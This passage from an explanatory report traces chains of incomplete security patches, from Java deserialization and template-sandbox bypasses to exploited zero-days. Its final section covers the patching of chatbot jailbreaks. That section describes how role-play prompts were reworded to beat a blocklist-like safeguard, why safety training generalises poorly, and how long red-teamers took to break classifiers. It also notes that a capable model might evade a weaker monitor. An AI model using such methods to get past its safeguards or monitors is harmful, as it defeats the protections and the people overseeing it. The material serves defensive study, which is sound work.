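Similar chains of bypasses continue in closed-source products, where outsiders have less information about what went wrong. In August 2024, SolarWinds fixed CVE-2024-28986, a Java deserialization flaw that attackers were exploiting in Web Help Desk, its software for tracking support requests. Researchers at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, found a way around the fix, and SolarWinds released a hotfix for the bypass, CVE-2024-28988, that October. In September 2025, SolarWinds released another hotfix for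 CVE-2025-26399, which it acknowledged was a bypass of the October patch.

Vendors rarely document a chain of fixes this clearly. The three fixes took 13 months, and the vendor didn't identify the precise mistake in each one in its notices. The checks were most likely too narrow, since attackers kept reaching deserialization in the same part of the product.

When the third fix appeared, Scott Caveza of Tenable told SC Media that it was too early to know whether attackers would exploit the latest flaw. Attackers later did exploit it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-26399* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 March 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. The third fix may still have worked, because attackers may have found only servers without it. SolarWinds has since fixed further critical flaws in Web Help Desk, and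 BeyondMachines' *SolarWinds Patches Critical RCE and Auth Bypass Flaws in Web Help Desk* advises users to upgrade to version 2026.1.

SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents inside an organisation, went through two rounds much faster. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a researcher from Viettel Cyber Security combined two flaws to take over a SharePoint server. One let the attacker pose as a legitimate user, and the other let them run code. Microsoft patched them on 8 July as CVE-2025-49706 and CVE-2025-49704. Attacks were already under way when Microsoft published *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) eleven days later. CISA (2025) told organisations to search for three internet addresses, especially between 18 and 19 July.

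Microsoft gave the new flaws their own numbers, CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771, and did not call the July patches failures. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), it said the new updates had "more robust protections" than the old ones. Trend Micro wrote in *Proactive Security for CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771 SharePoint Attacks* that the initial patches "were not fully complete". The July patches were failed first fixes, because customers who had installed them were still open to the same kind of takeover. Customers running the 2016 edition waited longer than the others for the new updates.

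### Keras model files

Keras is a Python library for building neural networks. Developers can save a trained model to a file and share it. The file describes how to rebuild the model's layers, and that description can name Python functions, though people who download the file tend to think of it as data. One type of layer, the Lambda layer, contains code. JFrog, a software security company, explains that CVE-2024-3660, published in April 2024, let attackers hide hostile code in a Lambda layer and have it run when somebody loaded the model.

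By then Keras had a safe mode, which refuses to load code from Lambda layers. In March 2025 another vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, showed that safe mode had missed a code path, because a file could instead name functions that were already on the user's machine. The maintainers responded by restricting which packages a file could draw on, mainly to Keras and its companion libraries.

That was an allowlist, but a very broad one, and it lasted five months. Some of Keras's many functions do things that a model file shouldn't be able to request, such as handling files. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) records that an attacker could bypass the fix by passing hostile arguments to Keras's own functions, even in safe mode. The maintainers fixed this bypass, tracked as CVE-2025-8747. An allowlist of packages has some of the weaknesses of a blocklist, because the permitted set grows whenever the maintainers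 add a function to a permitted package. A narrower list would name individual layers and functions.

Keras matters here because it is neither old nor written in Java, and its maintainers had a decade of other projects' mistakes to learn from. Agent frameworks also save and restore objects, and both LangChain and LangGraph have had deserialization flaws.

### Why evaluators are hard to confine

A template is text with gaps for a program to fill, such as a letter with a space for the customer's name. Many template engines allow expressions in the gaps, for example to look up the customer's latest order or format a date. The engine evaluates each expression using the program's own objects, which is convenient but also creates the security problem.

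In Java and Python, code can go from an object to its class, then to other classes, and eventually to functions that open files or start programs. An attacker who can write an expression that starts from an ordinary string may therefore be able to reach the rest of the system. The attacker can write each step as a property or method call, whereas a deserialization attacker has to find a suitable gadget chain in existing code.

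To confine an evaluator, maintainers have to check every step, including steps inside the methods an expression calls. As before, a blocklist of classes fails because the program can contain classes the maintainers have never seen. Even a complete list fails if one operation looks up properties without checking it. The structural fix is to give templates only plain data, such as text and numbers, and to write them in a language that can't call the program's methods. But many existing templates depend on calling methods, so maintainers usually try to filter the calls instead. n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, has had to confine a similar evaluator.

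### Struts, Jinja2 and Log4j

Apache Struts, a framework for Java web applications, uses an expression language called OGNL to connect web pages with the application's objects. The first CVE for hostile OGNL in a request dates from 2007. In 2013, the maintainers fixed CVE-2013-1966, in which Struts evaluated request parameters while building links, but the fix was incomplete and they soon had to publish CVE-2013-2115. Attackers later stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through CVE-2017-5638, a variant in a different place, where Struts evaluated text from a malformed upload request while preparing an error message.

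In Struts, request data kept reaching the expression evaluator by new routes, and the evaluator's blocklist of classes and packages repeatedly proved incomplete. The maintainers worked on both problems, but patching one route left others open. In December 2020 they fixed CVE-2020-17530, in which Struts could evaluate some page attributes twice, treating the result of the first evaluation as a new expression. In April 2022 they announced that this fix had also been incomplete and issued CVE-2021-31805. Struts 6.4 introduced an optional allowlist of classes in 2024, and Struts 7 turned it on by default at the end of that year.

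Jinja2, the best-known template engine for Python, has a shorter chain of bypasses. Its sandbox for untrusted templates checks each property that a template reads. But Python strings have a formatting method that can also read properties, and it does so in Python's own code, where the sandbox can't check them. The maintainers added a check for this method in December 2016 to address the flaw later listed as CVE-2016-10745.

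Jinja2's maintainers then had to add three more fixes. The first, for CVE-2019-10906 in April 2019, covered a closely related formatting method that the 2016 fix had left unchecked. The second, for CVE-2024-56326 in December 2024, was needed because a template could store a reference to the formatting method and have other code call it later. That attack worked only in applications with a suitable custom filter, since Jinja2's built-in filters didn't make such a call. The third, for CVE-2025-27516 in March 2025, addressed a built-in filter that could fetch the method without going through the sandbox's usual lookup.

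All four flaws led to the same Python feature, and each of the last three used a code path that earlier fixes had missed. Such flaws are difficult to prevent because Python offers many ways to get hold of a method, and the sandbox has to recognise all of them. Poor understanding of the flaw is not a good explanation, since Jinja2's maintainers knew from the start exactly which operation was dangerous. The 2025 fix improved the design a little by making that filter use the normal lookup instead of adding a special case. Jinja2's documentation still warns developers not to rely on the sandbox alone.

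Log4j, a Java library for writing log files, evaluated expressions of a certain form when they appeared in log messages, and most of its users didn't know this. One type of expression could fetch an object from another computer. Programs routinely log text that strangers send them, so almost anybody could supply such an expression. The vulnerability, CVE-2021-44228, became public on 9 December 2021, and the maintainers announced version 2.15.0 as the fix the next day.

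That release turned off evaluation in messages by default and restricted remote fetching. The fix failed because some configurations inserted outside data into the log by another route, where Log4j still evaluated it. The maintainers at first thought this flaw, CVE-2021-45046, could only crash a program, and gave it a severity score of 3.7 out of 10. They raised the score to 9.0 after researchers showed attackers could use it to run code.

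By then they had already released version 2.16.0, on 13 December, which removed evaluation in messages and disabled the remote feature unless an administrator enabled it. Two more CVEs followed in December, but neither reopened the original hole. CVE-2021-45105 was an old fault in which an expression that referred to itself could crash the program, and CVE-2021-44832 required an attacker who could already change the logging configuration. December 2021 therefore saw one failed first fix, a structural fix that held, and two related flaws that people found because so many of them were examining Log4j, although news coverage often presented it as four failed attempts to fix one bug.

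### How long a better fix took

The table measures time from the first CVE in each chain to an allowlist or structural fix. The fix counts include only the fixes described above, except for Jackson and Struts, where they include the wider series.

| Chain | First CVE | Fixes | Why fixes failed | Allowlist or structural fix | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebLogic, T3 and IIOP | November 2015 | 7 | Missed code path, narrow checks, missing from one release | Optional allowlist, July 2021 | 5.7 |
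| WebLogic, XML | April 2017 | 4 | Narrow checks | Allowlist, June 2019 | 2.2 |
| Jackson | 2017 | About 30 | Narrow checks | Optional allowlist, September 2019; bypassed in 2026 | About 2 |
| XStream | 2013 | 7 | Narrow checks, one regression | Default allowlist, August 2021 | Nearly 8 |
| Web Help Desk | August 2024 | 3 | Probably narrow checks | None announced with the third fix | – |
| SharePoint | July 2025 | 2 | Probably narrow checks | None announced with the second fix | – |
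| Keras | April 2024 | 3 | Missed code path, narrow check | Allowlist of packages, March 2025; bypassed by August | 0.9 |
| Struts | 2007 | More than 15 | Missed code paths, narrow checks | Default allowlist, end of 2024 | About 17 |
| Jinja2 sandbox | December 2016 | 4 | Missed code paths | None by March 2025 | More than 8 |
| Log4j | December 2021 | 4 | Missed code path | Evaluation in messages removed, December 2021 | 0.01 |

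Log4j's maintainers were able to remove the feature within days because hardly anybody needed it. They were also under extraordinary pressure, but that can't be the whole explanation, since attackers were exploiting Struts in 2017 and it did not get a default allowlist until seven years later. Struts pages need expressions to work, so the maintainers couldn't remove them without breaking users' applications. Even an allowlist required finding out which classes those applications legitimately used.

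Users do most of that work. After XStream changed its default, applications that hadn't listed their own types stopped loading some of their data until a developer listed those types. Moving to Struts 7 also requires a newer version of Java, and developers have to mark which parts of an application a web request may set. A WebLogic administrator who wants an allowlist must first turn on a mode that records every class the server and its applications deserialize, and then decide when the recording is complete. A class used only in the annual accounts could easily be missing. Oracle understandably leaves this choice to customers, but those who never make it still rely on a blocklist.

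The table's dates also overstate how quickly users were protected when the protection was optional. Jackson had an allowlist after about two years, but upgrading didn't configure it, and developers who kept using the older methods got little benefit. The table shows XStream taking nearly four times as long because its date is for a change of default. An allowlist first became available in XStream after only a few months.

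The XStream and Log4j chains have ended, in that researchers no longer keep finding new ways to run code against the default settings. The libraries still have other flaws. For example, stack.watch's *Xstream Xstream* lists a later XStream flaw that exhausts a server's resources, which an allowlist of types doesn't prevent. WebLogic's XML chain appears to have ended with the allowlist of June 2019. Jackson's blocklist chain has ended for applications that use the validator, but the 2026 bypasses show that the validator needs maintenance too. Jinja2's sandbox still depends on catching every route to a dangerous method, so its chain could resume.

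It's harder to tell whether the chain of T3 and IIOP bypasses continues. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed three critical WebLogic flaws that attackers could exploit over those protocols without logging in. CyCognito's *Emerging Threat* calls them Java deserialization flaws, but *CVE-2026-60202* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classifies one of them as missing authentication. In November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-91470* (2026) reported another takeover flaw over the same protocols. Oracle publishes few technical details, so these flaws may involve new gadgets that the blocklist doesn't cover, or they may be unrelated mistakes. Either way, servers that accept T3 and IIOP connections from untrusted networks are still at risk eleven years after the first fix, and Oracle recommends blocking such connections at the firewall.

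## Variants of patched flaws in real attacks, 2019–2026

Researchers found many of the bypasses described above, but attackers look for bypasses too. Some of the best evidence comes from zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. In May 2019, Google's Project Zero team published a list of known zero-days in the kinds of product it researches and began to analyse them more closely. Many were closely related to previously patched flaws.

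### How defenders hunt for variants

Stone (2022) describes variant hunting as starting with the root cause of one reported flaw, the programming mistake that made the sample attack possible. In variant analysis, defenders may then search the code for the same pattern (AI systems now do some of this), audit the whole component, or work out why their fuzzer missed the flaw. A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. In patch analysis, defenders compare the proposed fix with the root cause. Stone wants vendors to show the planned fix early to whoever reported the flaw, so that a second person can check it before release.

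After one attack on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, its developers noticed that their fuzzer could not produce the kind of code that triggers the exploited flaw. They extended the fuzzer, and a Project Zero researcher found a similar flaw, CVE-2022-4906, according to Groß of V8's security team.

The search for variants often has to go beyond the product in the original report. In *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024*, Girnus (2025) describes how the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) studied attacks that disguised the type of a downloaded file in Windows, then found that Microsoft's Edge browser allowed a similar trick. He blames the way large vendors organise their work, because each product team fixes its own product without telling the others.

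Google Project Zero calls a patch complete only if it is correct (it ends all exploitation of the vulnerability) and comprehensive (it covers all variants). An incorrect patch is always a failed first fix. A correct patch that isn't comprehensive has failed only if the remaining variants break the rule the vendor said it had restored.

### Four attacks on JScript

Between December 2018 and January 2020, one group of attackers exploited four related flaws in JScript, an old JavaScript engine that Internet Explorer 11 still enabled by default. JScript's garbage collector frees memory that a script no longer needs. To do this safely, it must track every variable that still refers to an object. JScript sometimes failed to track a variable while running a callback, a function that the script supplies for the engine to call. The collector could then free an object that was still in use, which let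 an attacker corrupt memory.

Ivan Fratric of Project Zero had found several flaws of this type in January 2018. The attackers used another, CVE-2018-8653, in December 2018. In September 2019 they used CVE-2019-1367, which involved the list of arguments passed to a sorting callback. Microsoft's patch for that flaw did not work. The original demonstration still ran on patched machines, and the attackers kept exploiting the flaw.

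Microsoft tried again in November 2019 with a patch for CVE-2019-1429, which addressed the September flaw and a variant that Fratric had found in a different callback. Two months later, Google caught the attackers using CVE-2020-0674. The only difference from the September flaw was that the script referred to the arguments by name instead of through the list. Microsoft patched that too, and in April 2020 it fixed another flaw of the same type, CVE-2020-0968.

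Replaying the known exploit would have caught the failed patch of September 2019, but finding the other gaps required asking which other variables the collector might miss. In her review of 2019, Stone wrote that the industry "can't give attackers four chances at the same bug". The attackers used the same exploitation method in all four attacks, so they needed little new work each time.

### Missed code paths in Chrome

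V8 went through a similar sequence, even though its developers are experienced. Some objects on a web page have an interceptor, code that runs whenever a script sets one of the object's properties. V8 checked whether the property existed, ran the interceptor, and then relied on the earlier check. But the interceptor could run the page's own code, which could add the property in the meantime. V8 then added it a second time, which corrupted the object, and attackers used the corruption to run code.

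Google first patched this mistake as CVE-2021-30551, after an attack in 2021. The developers added a safe routine, but only for properties that an object inherits from another object. In March 2022, attackers exploited the same mistake through an object's own properties, and Google patched it as CVE-2022-1096. Project Zero's *CVE-2022-1096* suggests that the attackers found the second flaw by variant analysis, because anyone reading the 2021 patch could see that it covered only one of two branches.

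The new fix, released on 25 March 2022, covered both branches but missed a separate function that scripts can use to define a property. Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero reported the gap five days later, according to a Chrome release note reproduced in the Vulners vulnerability database, and Google fixed it as CVE-2022-1232. The 2021 and 2022 fixes had each missed a code path, but a defender seems to have found the second one before attackers did.

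Glazunov had found another failed Chrome fix in February 2020, when he discovered that attackers had been exploiting CVE-2019-13764, a flaw in how V8 worked out the type of a loop counter. Google had patched the flaw three months earlier without knowing about the attacks, and the patch had drawn little scrutiny until they were discovered. Glazunov found that the patch was too narrow, because its developers had assumed that the step size could not change during the loop. An attacker could have bypassed it by changing only a couple of lines. The developers' second patch closed that gap but introduced a new vulnerability.

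### Project Zero's counts

Project Zero published the share of zero-days that were variants for 2020 and for the first half of 2022. Google's Threat Analysis Group, which took over the work, published the share for all of 2022 in *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

| Period | Zero-days | Variants | Share | Variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
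| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | 50% | At least 4 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% | 8 |

The figures for 2021 are not comparable. Stone wrote in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* that only two of 58 zero-days stood out as novel, but she was comparing general bug types and attack methods, which is a much looser test.

Google gives four possible reasons for the rise in the table from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022: patching may have got worse, attackers may have exploited more variants, and defenders may have become better at detecting attacks that use variants or at recognising variants. Google thinks the answer is probably a combination. With samples this small, the rise could also easily be chance.

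Some of the variants in the table clearly resulted from a failed first fix, but not all did. The first zero-day of 2022 got around Microsoft's 2021 patch for the part of Windows that manages windows on the screen. In an iPhone display driver, Apple's developers had checked that a size was not too large but forgot to check that it was not too small. Two others from 2022, in Windows and in Apple's browser engine WebKit, were regressions, meaning that the flaws had been fixed but later came back.

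The 2020 list also includes a flaw in Apple's font software, which shared its origins with Microsoft's. Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw in its own copy in 2015, but Apple had no earlier fix that could have failed. Stone doubts that anyone exploited the Firefox flaw on the list, because nobody she knew of could trigger it without shutting down the program. The share of zero-days that resulted from failed first fixes must therefore be lower than the share of variants, but Project Zero did not publish it separately.

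### Google's reviews since 2022

The 2022 share appears to be the last that Google published. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) counts 97 zero-days for 2023, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 for 2025. Neither review gives the number of variants. For 2024, SecurityWeek reported Google's count as 75, which Google later revised to 78. The newer reviews focus on who carries out the attacks and which products they target.

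Google also changed what it counted. The 2023 review combined the Threat Analysis Group's records with those of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which raised the total for 2022 from 41 to 62. Depending on how many of the 21 additional flaws were variants, the share for 2022 could be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Nobody seems to have classified them, so the 41% figure applies only to the original 41 flaws.

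The mix of targets has also changed. In 2025, 48% of zero-days were in products for organisations, such as firewalls and business software, and less than 10% were in browsers, where many of the earlier variants were found. A share from 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to current attacks, even if the quality of vendors' patches hasn't changed.

In some cases, attackers still get around recent patches. In November 2023, Microsoft fixed CVE-2023-36025, a flaw that let attackers avoid Windows SmartScreen's warnings about suspicious files. By December, the group Water Hydra was avoiding the same warnings through CVE-2024-21412. Microsoft patched this in February 2024 and issued a broader fix, for CVE-2024-29988, in April. Girnus calls the November patch "quite narrow" and the February one a partial fix for the immediate threat. In July 2025, attackers got around SharePoint patches even faster.

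### Shorter deadlines for bad patches

ZDI buys flaws from researchers, many of whom find them before attackers do. Its spokesman, Dustin Childs, told IT Brew reporter Hurley (2022) that 10% to 20% of the flaws it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. This is a follow-up share, measured on ZDI's purchases instead of on new CVEs. Childs gave a rough range and no underlying count. ZDI expected to disclose about 1,700 vulnerabilities in 2022, so the range would correspond to roughly 170 to 340 of them.

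That August, ZDI began giving vendors less time to repair such flaws. It normally allows 120 days before it publishes. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, set three shorter limits:

- 30 days for most critical flaws where ZDI has detected attacks or expects them
- 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws where the original patch gives some protection
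- 90 days for the rest

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* still sets the same limits. Project Zero's rule can be harsher, because under the policy Willis (2021) set out, a variant of a flaw the team had already reported got no new deadline. Project Zero added the details to the original report, which might already be public.

The argument for a short deadline is that customers who installed the bad patch believe they are safe. Gorenc also writes that ZDI's earlier move from a 180-day deadline to a 120-day one helped reduce the time vendors took. But Project Zero acknowledges that speed and thoroughness can conflict. Childs blamed poor patches on companies that move their engineers to the next version and have no dedicated testers. Such a company could meet a 30-day deadline by adding another narrow check. The deadline is easier to defend when attacks are already under way, because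 even a partial fix then protects some customers.

Bad patches also make customers less willing to install good ones. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches*, Childs gave the example of PrintNightmare, a Windows flaw whose 2021 patch was easy to bypass and stopped many printers from working. He said some administrators were still reluctant to install updates a year later in case printing broke again.

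### Why these shares exceed the failure rate

The best estimates for ordinary software suggest that about a tenth of security fixes fail, yet 25% to 41% of the zero-days in Project Zero's full-year counts were variants. Both can be true because attackers favour incompletely fixed flaws, where they can learn the mistake from the patch and reach it by another route that is still open. Gorenc told TechTarget that researchers sometimes offered ZDI a bypass within hours of a patch.

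A simple calculation shows how much this preference could matter. Let *v* be the share of all usable flaws that are variants of patched ones, and suppose that attackers are *k* times as likely to exploit a variant as any other flaw. The expected attack share is then

*kv* / (*kv* + 1 − *v*)

The share of attacks that use variants isn't enough to infer the quality of patches, because it also depends on how strongly attackers prefer variants, which nobody has measured. In an invented example where 10% of usable flaws are variants, 10% of attacks would use variants if attackers had no preference, 25% if they were three times as likely to choose a variant as another flaw, and 40% if they were six times as likely. The share would also be 40% if 40% of usable flaws were variants and attackers had no preference.

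Uneven detection may further inflate the share of known attacks that use variants of patched flaws. Project Zero could study only the attacks that somebody noticed, and Stone wrote in her review of 2019 that too many went undetected to support firm conclusions. More than half of that year's known zero-days were in Microsoft products, probably, she thought, because more people were looking for attacks there. Defenders may similarly find it easier to spot attacks that resemble ones they have already seen.

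Attackers can learn from patches to closed-source products too. Project Zero (2019) reports that they quickly work out the full details of a flaw even with only the compiled software and no technical data from the vendor.

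## Patching jailbreaks and prompt-injection leaks, 2022–2026

Getting around a fix in a chatbot takes even less analysis, because a user can type a different prompt and see whether the model answers. OpenAI and other providers have blocked one jailbreak after another since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and users have kept finding new ones. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to break some of the best-defended models, but they still succeed.

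### Shared prompts in 2022 and 2023

Many early jailbreaks were role-play prompts. People posted working ones on Reddit and Discord, providers retrained their models or added filters, and reworded versions appeared.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed this cycle for a year in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, and grouped these into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for an average of 42 days, while the larger families circulated for an average of 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users keep adapting the prompts that work, although a prompt can circulate after it has stopped working.

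To find out how long the prompts worked, the team tested 55 from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, from different dates. They combined each prompt with each of 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and counted how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
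|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures in the first column are high because the questions covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model usually discussed without a jailbreak. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of questions asked directly and 52% of those asked with a jailbreak.

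The prompts worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one, but most had stopped working by November. OpenAI seems to have blocked the prompts themselves rather than made the model more careful about the questions. The November version still answered just as many questions when the team asked them directly, but it refused even simple arithmetic when the question came with one of the prompts. Shen and colleagues think OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised known jailbreaks, which would make it a kind of blocklist.

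The safeguard was too narrow. The team raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7% by changing a few words, and they typically needed fewer than ten attempts to beat a prompt's original success rate. The safeguard also missed some less popular jailbreaks, as three of the 129 prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time. OpenAI never announced the safeguard, so it doesn't strictly count as a failed first fix, but it failed in the same way as many of the blocklists in ordinary software.

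A provider can add a jailbreak to such a list only after seeing it, and some Discord users tried to keep their prompts hidden by asking others not to repost them in public. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

### Why training on examples leaves gaps

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples and rewarding the responses they prefer. This changes the model's tendencies but doesn't produce a rule that code can enforce on every input. Nobody can read the trained model and list the requests it will refuse. When a new jailbreak appears, developers can add it to the training examples, and the model will probably refuse that prompt and others like it. They have to test whether it also refuses prompts that are less similar.

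Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training often doesn't extend far enough. One is what they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The model may then give a harmful answer because refusing would go against the rest of its training.

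The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples than the text from which it learns language. The model can therefore understand some requests in forms that the safety training never covered, and it may answer them as it would harmless ones.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests in the study, and on all 32 requests in a smaller set from the two companies' own red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The companies had used such examples in safety training, so the models had learned to refuse these requests when asked plainly, but not in every form. The study counted any reply on the forbidden topic as a success without checking its accuracy, so these figures measure how often the models failed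 to refuse, not how much harm the answers could have done.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem. Training a larger model towards the same conflicting goals doesn't remove the conflict. A larger model can also process more kinds of input, so its safety training covers a smaller share of them unless developers extend that training to match. They concluded that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

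Later data supports part of this argument. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker model monitors it, because the attacker may be able to communicate in a way the monitor doesn't understand.

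The paper's larger claim, that jailbreaks may be inherent in current methods of safety training, is harder to judge. Companies have since trained models that refuse far more attacks, so the gaps can at least shrink. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation, from tests that combined attacks a model could resist individually. If that result holds widely, a provider could verify the fix for every known jailbreak separately and still leave the model vulnerable to two of them used together.

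### Faster patches and separate classifiers

A provider that can't train a model to resist every jailbreak can try to repair each failure quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this approach. The defender collects a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variations, and trains a separate guard model to recognise them. On the study's benchmark, this greatly reduced the success of both the example attacks and others the guard had not been trained on, while the system refused only modestly more harmless requests.

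The variations help the guard learn a type of attack instead of one wording, which addresses the weakness that Shen and colleagues found in OpenAI's safeguard. But the defender still has to notice the attack first, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private, as some Discord users tried to do, may be able to use it for a long time before any rapid response begins.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic defense that depends less on having seen a particular attack. The developers listed the kinds of content to allow and forbid, generated a large set of training examples from those categories, and trained two classifiers, which are separate models that decide whether text is acceptable. One screens users' inputs, and the other screens the model's outputs. The output classifier works while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

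Checking outputs helps because attackers can disguise a request in endless ways, but a harmful answer has to contain certain information to be useful. An attacker who gets a reworded prompt past the model still has to get the answer past the classifier. Earlier versions of this idea had done badly. When Shen and colleagues tested three external safeguards in 2023, the best reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by only 9 percentage points, and the other two by 3 and 2. They suspected that the safeguards' training data was too limited, the problem Anthropic's generated examples were meant to solve.

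The output classifier in the first version of Anthropic's system read each answer without the conversation around it, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that judges the answer and the conversation together. Running a large classifier on every conversation would take a lot of compute, so lighter classifiers screen all the traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. Along with other savings, this cut the compute to a fortieth of what the new classifier needed on its own.

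The successor refused 0.05% of requests in real use. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many forbidden requests. No attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a strong result, though an attack that worked on seven of the eight would not have counted against the system. A month later, in February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

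Some defences look strong only because their developers tested them on a fixed set of old attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) took this approach to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and found that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, could bypass them. Testing a defence only on old attacks has the same weakness as retesting a software patch with the known exploit. The 1,700 hours of red-teaming are better evidence, since people were searching for weaknesses in that specific system.

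### How long experts need

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This suits defences meant to make attacks harder, because a pass-or-fail test would hide any progress. In its December 2025 report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, while the second's took more than seven hours. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

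This fortyfold increase comes from just two tests. The expert used an already public jailbreak in the first test, but AISI had to develop a new one in the second, so much of the difference may be due to whether the provider had blocked known attacks. AISI didn't name the systems, and they could belong to different companies. By then, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including the second of these two.

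The improvement was largest for biological misuse, where companies had concentrated their defences. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads an AISI red team, also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's classifiers, and the provider cannot patch copies people already have.

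Long testing before release doesn't prevent jailbreaks afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before it came out in August 2025, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers soon said they had jailbroken it.

The newest figures are mostly about hacking, a greater concern now that models are better at it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies' team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's latest chatbot. AISI then ran several rounds of tests on the safeguards of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, and OpenAI improved the system after each report. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI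 had worked to block the specific jailbreaks by the time of release, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

| Test | Forbidden subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, earlier of two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| UK AISI, system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| UK AISI, reported May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round |

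Ordinary attackers would probably need longer than this. AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors GPT-5.6's conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given AISI prototypes and let it turn off some protections to test others separately. But a determined group can spend weeks on an attack, and once it has a universal jailbreak, it can share the jailbreak with people who lack the skill to find one.

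OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-5.6 shows how a fix can pass a retest while the wider problem remains. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The retest covered only that attack, and AISI was finding others on the same model.

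Later in July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares four models under identical conditions and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, withstood the attacks. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because AISI had better access to the safeguards, and by the time of release OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported. The results show that some major companies still left their models open to cheap attacks that others had learned to stop.

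OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing against the new model as a regression test. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would still leave a persistent attacker with good odds if the model were the only defence. Suppose that the model refuses each attempt with probability *r*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

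1 − *rⁿ*

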